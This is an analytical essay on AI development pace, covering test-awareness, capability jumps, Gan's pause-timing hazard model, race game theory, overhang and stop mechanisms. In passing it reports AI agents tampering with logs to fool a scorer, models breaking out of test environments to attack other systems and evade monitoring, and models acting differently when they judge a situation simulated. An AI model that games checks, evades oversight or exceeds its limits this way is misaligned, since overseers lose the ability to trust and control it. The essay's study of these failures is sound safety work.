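Developers can learn about a model's later behavior from tests only if the model acts in roughly the same way when it thinks the stakes are real. In September, Anthropic reported that in a re-creation of its worst incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated.

This could be reassuring if the models would have refused had they thought the target was real. But calling a situation a simulation may have become a convenient excuse, which a model might use again in a real one. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations because the re-creation was a simulation. The more familiar worry is the opposite, that a model will behave well because it recognizes a test. In either case, the test score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a real situation than it appears.

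The same doubt applies to good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the July break-in, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, tried this 56 percent of the time when run without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Better training could explain the difference, since OpenAI had worked on this problem, but Astra might also have recognized that it was being tested. Evidence from ordinary work, where a model has no reason to suspect a test, would help separate the two explanations.

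### How large the steps are

Iterative deployment relies on the assumption that each new system is only somewhat stronger than the last. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used as a rough check on this assumption. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174.

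A five-point gain is about four months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI had not yet released Astra on September 1, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, so the frontier made that gain in ten weeks at most, nearly twice as fast as the trend. Six days after that brief, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. By this measure, the autumn's releases brought faster progress than usual but not enormous leaps.

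An average over many benchmarks can hide a large jump in one dangerous ability. While testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

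Developers may also learn how large an advance a system is only after building it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. By September 1 it had confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold. OpenAI had time to strengthen the safeguards before release, but the capability already existed inside the company.

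The index also gives a rough idea of how far the technology travels before people notice a problem.

| Failure | Began | Developer recognized it | Rise in the best score at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 24, 2025 | 3 days later | 0.1 points |
| OpenAI models reaching the internet | May 26, 2026 | About 8 weeks later | 2 points |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 3 to 4 months later | About 4 points |
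| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | About 7 months later | About 8 points |

Frontier AI systems gained more points on the index in the seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident than they did between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Nobody knows how many points separate a survivable warning from a failure that people would not survive, or whether the index measures the abilities that matter most. If the gap were only five points, a single release as large as those in the autumn could cross most of it, and the frontier would cross all of it during a seven-month delay.

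### Failures that people could still stop

In all these cases, people could still shut the system down. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in a day, and after the break-in it locked away the research model's weights. None of the models tried to keep control of anything once its developer intervened. These cases therefore provide no direct evidence about a system that could prevent its developer from stopping it, the situation in what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try."

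The record also contains only the failures that someone found. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did try to tamper with logs, but to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI and studied activity from a single week in July (METR, 2026). A more careful group of agents that hid its work from human readers might not have appeared in the record at all.

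Researchers can learn something about larger failures by producing them deliberately. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that had allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to evade monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to that degree. This supports the premise that small harms resemble larger ones, because a tendency to cheat on routine tasks grew into something much more dangerous, though only in simulations where no one was at risk.

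A remedy that kept working as models became stronger would better support Christiano and Barak's optimism. Anthropic's results are partly encouraging. In its re-creation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. OpenAI's improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was larger. But each comparison covers only one or two generations and uses tests that the developers built from failures they had already seen. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

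## When on the path does slowing down help most?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 because something had gone wrong. A government that plans ahead can choose when to slow down, but if a rival country is close behind, it can delay only for a limited time. A rate limit spreads that delay over the whole path. Bostrom would put it at the end, once the finished system exists, while others would put it at the start. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* provides a single model for comparing these choices.

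### A laboratory with three uses for its computers

The model covers the takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example. This takeoff starts with AI that fully automates software engineering, ends with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task, and takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

An AI laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research. Better models also speed it up, and the last model does research ten times as fast as the first on the same chips. Progress therefore starts slowly, and the laboratory covers the second half of the capability range in the last three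 months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the hazard rate:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−*S*).

State and step hazard both rise with capability, and knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later hazard. Returns diminish, since giving safety research twenty times its usual share of computing makes the laboratory learn only 2.7 times as fast.

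At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 to 1.2 a month. The cumulative hazard is 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months.

A regulator may want to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could overtake the laboratory at any level. A laboratory at full speed exceeds the ceiling from month 13 onward.

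### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the laboratory stops advancing for a month, continues its safety research, and then resumes at its old pace. Step hazard stops during the pause because capability isn't rising, but state hazard continues. Call this hazard of standing still *w*. Over the month the laboratory gains an amount *m* of safety knowledge, which removes roughly a fraction *m* of all the hazard still ahead, *A*. The pause therefore saves about

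*mA* − *w*.

A longer pause saves less per month, because each month of research removes the same fraction of a smaller remaining hazard. A pause of *d* months saves (*mA* − *w*) × (1 − e^(−*md*))/*m*. With the usual share of computing for safety, *m* is 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, and a 12-month pause saves about 7.8 times as much as a one-month pause.

Gan's formulas give these values along the full-speed path.

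| Month the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (*A*) | Saved by a month's learning (*mA*) | Hazard of standing still (*w*) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.080 | 0.083 | About 0 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A month's pause does more harm than good after month 15.9, when two thirds of the danger still lies ahead. By then the current model is about 35 times as dangerous to keep running as the first one was, so the benefit of a month of ordinary safety research no longer outweighs the danger of a month of exposure. If the laboratory moves its capability computing into safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and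 pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

If all the danger were step hazard, standing still would add no danger, and even a month's delay very late on the path would help. It would help less than an early delay, because less hazard would remain for what was learned during the delay to reduce.

### A year at the start

Gan next lets the laboratory use the whole 12 months for a single pause. During the pause, the laboratory moves its capability computing into safety research, and afterward it follows its original schedule a year late. In the base case, pausing at the start cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start gives a lower risk.

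Gan tests two reasons to expect a later pause to be better. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and lessons from weak models may not fully apply to strong ones.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
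| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

The best time to start slowing down is well after the beginning only if safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge fades. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only three percentage points. Capability rises slowly at first, so by month 9 the laboratory has covered less than a fifth of the capability range, and safety research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start.

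Waiting to pause also leaves the earlier months unprotected. By month 12, a laboratory at full speed has run a risk of nearly 15 percent, as much as its total risk would be if it had paused at the start. If early lessons last, a pause that begins after month 12 can't do better than one at the start, however productive safety research has become.

Waiting to slow down looks somewhat better if the takeoff is slower. When Gan stretches the takeoff to 36 months, the best time to start slowing down in the last case moves to month 26, and waiting lowers the risk by about six points. With constant productivity and lasting knowledge, the best time is still the start of the takeoff.

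An early pause helps a little even if safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so if the laboratory then resumes capability research with the usual share of that power, it passes through the most dangerous levels faster. In this case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. This result requires step hazard to be proportional to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the fast catch-up could cancel the benefit, which is the usual worry about overhang.

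### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

A regulator has to announce a ceiling and a deadline before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. If its productivity turns out to be low, the laboratory may need years to meet the ceiling, and the regulator will have to abandon either the ceiling or the deadline.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes in the base case, one halving takes 2.9 months with every chip devoted to safety research, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months of learning. The deadline allows 30 months in total, 18 of full-speed development plus 12 of delay. Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive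 as in the base case. Changing when the laboratory pauses or slows down doesn't remove this limit, because it still has to produce the same knowledge.

That limit is optimistic, since it allows no computing power for developing the technology. Gan therefore looks for a policy that comes close to it. Under this policy, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months. It then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

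This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the base value, which is 21 percent above the theoretical minimum. Most of the gap comes from step hazard. An advancing laboratory faces danger from both its current model and the next step, so at the end it needs one more halving than the calculation of the minimum includes. This analysis does not show whether some other policy would work when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the base value.

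Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the laboratory's services over five years. In return, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent if the productivity of safety research is 0.69 times the base value, and to 2 percent if it equals the base value. A regulator with good evidence that productivity was no lower than the base value could ask for much less. The policy that keeps both promises with the smallest loss to customers would then involve 7.5 months of learning and a loss of 4.1 percent, though it would leave a risk of about 8 percent. Better evidence about safety research therefore reduces the loss to customers and makes the promises more credible.

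Learning first depends heavily on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it stops being useful as capability rises, the learn-and-replay policy succeeds only if safety research is at least 7% more productive than Gan's base value.

### The argument for saving time until later

The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is more useful late in the takeoff, because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and government. It therefore prefers a well-run risk threshold to its own compute minimums, which add most of their extra time while AI capability is low.

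Gan compares several rules of this kind, adjusting those that delay development so that each uses the full 12 months. The table gives the fall in risk, in percentage points, from 75 percent at full speed. A negative number means the risk rose.

| Rule | Base case | Safety research half as productive | Productivity triples along the way | Danger continues after the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums throughout | 59 | 35 | 63 | 64 |
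| One pause at its best start, with capability computing moved to safety | 55 | 35 | 55 | 56 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 11 | −21 | 65 | 52 |
| Only older models may do AI research | 7 | −6 | 19 | 30 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, with no delay | 29 | 15 | 36 | 33 |

In Gan's base case, compute minimums work because most of the delay they cause comes early, a feature the AI Futures Project counts against them. More than eight of the twelve months of delay come before the laboratory has covered a fifth of the capability range. Spending time at that stage adds little risk because the models are not yet very dangerous, and the knowledge gained reduces risk at every later stage.

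The ceiling does badly because it doesn't slow the laboratory until its models are dangerous, and then it holds the laboratory at that level. In the base case, the laboratory reaches the ceiling at month 13 and takes almost 17 more months to finish. At a hazard of 0.0492 per month, those months alone add about 0.83 to the cumulative hazard. When safety research is weak, the laboratory learns too little from 12 months of delay near the top to make up for the extra exposure, so the rule raises the total risk.

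If safety research becomes much more productive on the way up, the ceiling does better than the compute minimums, as the AI Futures Project would expect. But it does better in only two of the ten versions of safety research that Gan tries, by less than three points each time, and in the base case it does worse by 48 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Futures Project, because its risk threshold would also reward safety measures other than slowing down, while Gan's version of the ceiling only slows the laboratory and moves the freed computing into safety research.

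Gan's model also leaves out the project's first reason for slowing late, which is that going too fast is more dangerous near the end. In the model, the total step hazard does not depend on pace. If a faster pace made each late step more dangerous, slowing down near the end would reduce the risk directly, even if nobody learned anything.

Bostrom's plan depends on two assumptions that differ from Gan's. He assumes that safety research on the finished system initially reduces risk between 11 and 23 times as fast as research before it exists, whereas Gan considers at most a tripling. He also assumes that AI causes a catastrophe only at launch, whereas in Gan's scenario the final model carries a state hazard of 0.6 a month, even after the safety research done at full speed. Holding the model at that hazard for one month would create a risk of more than 40 percent. Whether a late pause is wise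 therefore depends largely on whether people can keep a very capable system in a laboratory without losing control of it.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that this hazard is not zero, though nobody knows whether it is anywhere near Gan's figure.

### When to start

Gan's takeoff period starts only when AI can do all software engineering, which is already late by most people's standards. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should have begun by roughly that point, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. The two therefore agree on when to begin but disagree on when most of the delay should come afterward. Gan's results don't directly show whether slowing down years earlier would help.

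*AI pause: the case for ASAP* lists the usual reasons for putting off a pause:

- More advanced AI would help with safety research during the pause.
- Governments may have only enough political support for one pause of a few months.
- If people stop development and nothing seems dangerous, the public may turn against AI safety.
- Today's models are not dangerous yet.

The essay calls all of these questionable. The second is the weakest because it treats willingness to pause as a fixed supply. A first pause could make later ones easier by giving inspectors practice and setting a precedent. The AI Futures Project makes the same two points, and adds that a government planning to pause later may change its mind, or may not agree that the time has come until even more dangerous systems exist. But pausing early could shrink the American lead and leave less room to slow down later.

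Supporters of a later pause answer that effort matters more than time. One of them estimates that, at the default pace, only a few months would separate AI able to automate safety work from AI far beyond human ability, with perhaps 7 percent of effort going to alignment. A two-year pause at that point, with 70 percent of effort on alignment, would give about ten times as much time and ten times as much effort per month. He guesses that this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third to a half. A critic expects much less benefit, because he thinks safety research needs feedback from developing and using new systems.

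*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* favors continuing to a chosen level of capability and pausing there, to gain time to make it safe to hand work over to AI. It acknowledges an earlier natural stopping point, the level beyond which developers might be unable to control smarter systems. The recommended plan involves some risk of losing control before the pause in exchange for more useful time later. In terms of *mA* − *w*, the plan increases *w* in the expectation of a much larger *m*.

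No pause can last indefinitely, either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that agree to pause. Their computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier in secret, and the other has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can hold only until month 18.9. An early pause that lasts too long may therefore collapse just before the dangerous part of the path.

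Spending more on safety early doesn't require any delay. In a companion paper, Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, and moving more of it at the beginning, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent while every level of capability still arrives on time. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. Starting early is again the better choice unless the productivity of safety research rises quickly.

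### Judgments, not measurements

None of the model's important inputs was measured. The year of delay comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted. The project gave the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk "for the sake of example". Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the model would reproduce another of those example figures, the 40 percent risk that might remain under good regulation. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power frozen and the usual share going to safety. The model therefore assumes that an early pause helps a great deal, so the fall to 15 percent is not independent evidence that it does.

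The overall level of risk has little effect on the best time to pause. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put it at 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, the best month to pause and the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling to match. At 25 percent the matching ceiling is 0.0102 a month, about a fifth of the original, so a regulator who kept the original ceiling would be promising much less.

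Starting early has an advantage mainly because of how Gan distributes the danger. Most of the danger comes near the end, half of it is state hazard, and it stops when the takeoff is complete. Standing still therefore adds almost no danger at first and a lot later. If danger continues after the takeoff, knowledge gained late can still reduce a lot of hazard, so late delay becomes more useful.

The other decisive input is how well lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about this. In Gan's least favorable case, half of the early knowledge still applies to stronger models, but if Yudkowsky is right, almost none of it does, and a pause at the start would have little effect beyond the faster catch-up afterward. Developers could begin to measure this by applying the same safety method to several successive models and recording how much of its effect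 remains. Anthropic's re-creation of its worst hacking incident is a first step, but it covers one kind of failure in a simulation.

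## Can anyone hold the pace and stop when warned?

In Gan's model, the laboratory slows down whenever the rule requires it. Real developers may face pressure from rivals, investors and governments to continue, and a stepwise plan works only if someone can still refuse to take the next step.

### Why rivals race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures how much the teams hate losing to each other.

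Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level at least 0.3 lower, and it gains by doing so if *s* − 0.3 is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore choose a safety level no higher than 0.3/*e*. If losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1), the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If *e* is 0.5, the chance is 40 percent. If the teams are equally skilled, neither takes any precautions.

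Armstrong and his coauthors found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's skill, because each team chooses once and can't respond to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time. In this model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only when the stronger firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge.

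In an example with invented numbers, two firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and by 5 percent if both pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge. If the hazard is constant, racing together is more profitable than pacing together when the hazard is below 5 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms cannot sustain restraint when the hazard is low, may settle into either racing or pacing when it is intermediate, and can settle only into pacing when it is high. But the firms in this model consider only their own profits, so in the example they would race even at a 4 percent yearly chance of human extinction, which would horrify almost everyone else.

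Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a new capability only when a company deploys it, the company can build a larger lead before they respond, so it has more to gain from breaking an agreement. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

Whether firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) covers firms that cannot restart after stopping and learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both race until a disaster occurs. With more trust, they can stop. Faster detection usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can backfire, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop first.

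*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a bleaker model, in which the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt all players equally, so its harm cancels out when a firm compares moving first with letting a rival do so. Greater danger therefore doesn't deter firms, and they deploy even when they expect to end up worse off. The harm cancels out only if the rival would go ahead regardless. If one firm's restraint leads the other to hold back too, restraint lowers the risk, and the potential harm gives firms a reason to hold back.

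Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

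Suppose you value a surviving world at 1 if your country leads it, 0.4 if the rival leads it, and 0.7 if the two share it. Rushing is then worth 0.5 to you whatever the rival does, while holding back is worth 0.16 if the rival rushes and 0.63 if it holds back. If you value a shared world halfway between the other two, holding back remains the better response to a rival that holds back unless you value a rival-led world at less than about 11 percent of one your country leads.

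Carlsmith concludes that assuming the other side will defect can be self-fulfilling. He adds that the game may be worse than either of these if one side doesn't believe in the danger, since that side will rush whatever anyone else does.

### What companies and lawmakers asked for in 2026

In January, the heads of two leading AI laboratories described something like a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

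Axios reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei made a more modest request for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block or reverse their release. He thought stronger measures might become necessary fairly soon, but did not want to get ahead of the evidence.

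By September he had changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons, that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because, he wrote, studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, he argued, so an extra year or two would be useful.

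His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

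In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes and three other state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all the leading AI laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would verify that they complied. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a substitute for law.

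An agreement between AI companies on pace might be illegal. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, and a company acting alone does not need one.

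AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law permits such cooperation.

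Sceptics had raised similar objections to July's Pacing the Frontier statement. The AI Daily Brief lists regulatory capture, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking Washington to halt work that the industry could halt itself. The last objection is partly right, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training for weeks without anyone's permission. But in the race models, a firm that stops for long while its rivals continue gives up its position and may not make anyone safer. The objection about capture is stronger, because a freeze would protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Regulators could reduce that advantage by limiting only the most capable models, leaving smaller companies free to catch up.

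### Overhang

Some opponents of slowing down argue that it merely lets danger build up, because once the restraint ends, developers can use all the chips and methods that accumulated in the meantime, and the resulting jump could be large.

Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If that continues through a two-year pause, and a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, the developer ends the pause with 16 times as much computing power and methods 8 times as efficient. It can then train a model with 128 times the effective computing power of its last one, which is seven doublings in a single step.

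The jump is harmful because it skips the levels in between, where warning signs might have appeared, even though it takes the developer no further than it would have gone without the pause. The jump is smaller if progress slows during the pause. Carlsmith expects better methods to arrive more slowly if fewer people work on capabilities and they have less computing power for experiments.

One reply is to limit the inputs too. The AI Futures Project would destroy data centers built during its deal if the deal collapsed, and MIRI would restrict research as well as chips. Chips are easier to control than research, because a few companies make them with rare equipment. Carlsmith thinks the monitoring needed to rule out secret work on algorithms worldwide would itself be frightening. Without that monitoring, a pause would work only for a limited time. At the estimated rate of progress in algorithms,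 a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. The estimated time for each halving of the computing power needed ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the first project might take anywhere between 17 months and nearly four years.

Governments could also raise the limit gradually when a pause ends, but this prevents a jump only while the limit remains in force. If the cap in the example doubled every three months after the pause, while the inputs kept doubling about every three and a half, developers would take 14 years to use up the stock, so a brief pause followed by a brief transition is not enough. Carlsmith similarly warns against imagining one pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and prefers restraints that apply again at each new level.

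A third reply is to put the spare computing power to other uses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes moving computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, new applications, safety research and defenses. Companies would then lose less by slowing down, so they would have less reason to break the limit. The overhang would remain, because a company can quickly move the same chips back to capability research. The shift still helps if, by then, the safety work has made the next models less dangerous or the defenses can withstand them.

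### What a working stop needs

Carlsmith's essay and IFP's recommendations suggest four requirements: a trigger that people agree on in advance, measurement by outsiders, someone with the authority to stop the work, and a rule for resuming it.

IFP wants regulators to specify beforehand which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, and to act only when developers cross a threshold. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept such a rule because it restricts little if developers never reach the threshold. But Amodei writes that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements, unimportant ones could take up nearly all the effort while the lists missed some of the largest risks. A trigger therefore needs regular revision, though a company revising its own trigger under pressure may loosen it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator avoids this problem because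 its cap follows the evidence, so later regulators have no reason to abandon it.

Outside measurement matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both missed break-ins that appeared in their own records. IFP also wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to get at least $84 million a year and to help industry build tools for checking activity inside data centers. Countries would need such tools to verify that other countries had slowed down.

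Carlsmith favors a national regulator that approves each potentially dangerous advance but builds no AI itself, as aviation regulators certify aircraft they don't make. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator. An international body might need to see American secrets to judge whether an American system is safe, and the United States would not trust the body's Chinese staff to keep them. Governments could share the secrets or put all development into one project, but Carlsmith worries that centralizing AI would concentrate power dangerously.

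Work should resume once another year's delay would do more harm than good. Carlsmith puts the background risk of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent a year, and the average person's risk of death at 0.75 percent a year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, delay is worthwhile until that risk falls to about 1 percent when weighed against the background catastrophe risk, or 7.5 percent when weighed against the average person's risk of death. He therefore objects to requiring formal proof of safety before work resumes.

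In September 2026 the White House and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies set deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each is to form a safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027.

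| Requirement | What existed in early December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's own rule to pause development at "Critical" hacking ability | A threshold that the companies share |
| Outside measurement | Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match, and a pledge by six companies to hire auditors | A date by which the auditors must finish |
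| Authority | Company executives, and a US government that had restricted access to two of Anthropic's models | A regulator with clear power to stop training |
| Rule for resuming | Each company's own judgment | A common standard |

None of the dated commitments limits how fast a company may advance, and no Chinese developer signed the accord. The US government can interrupt a product, as it did in June when its restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two models. But OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the break-in at Hugging Face, so the power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in.
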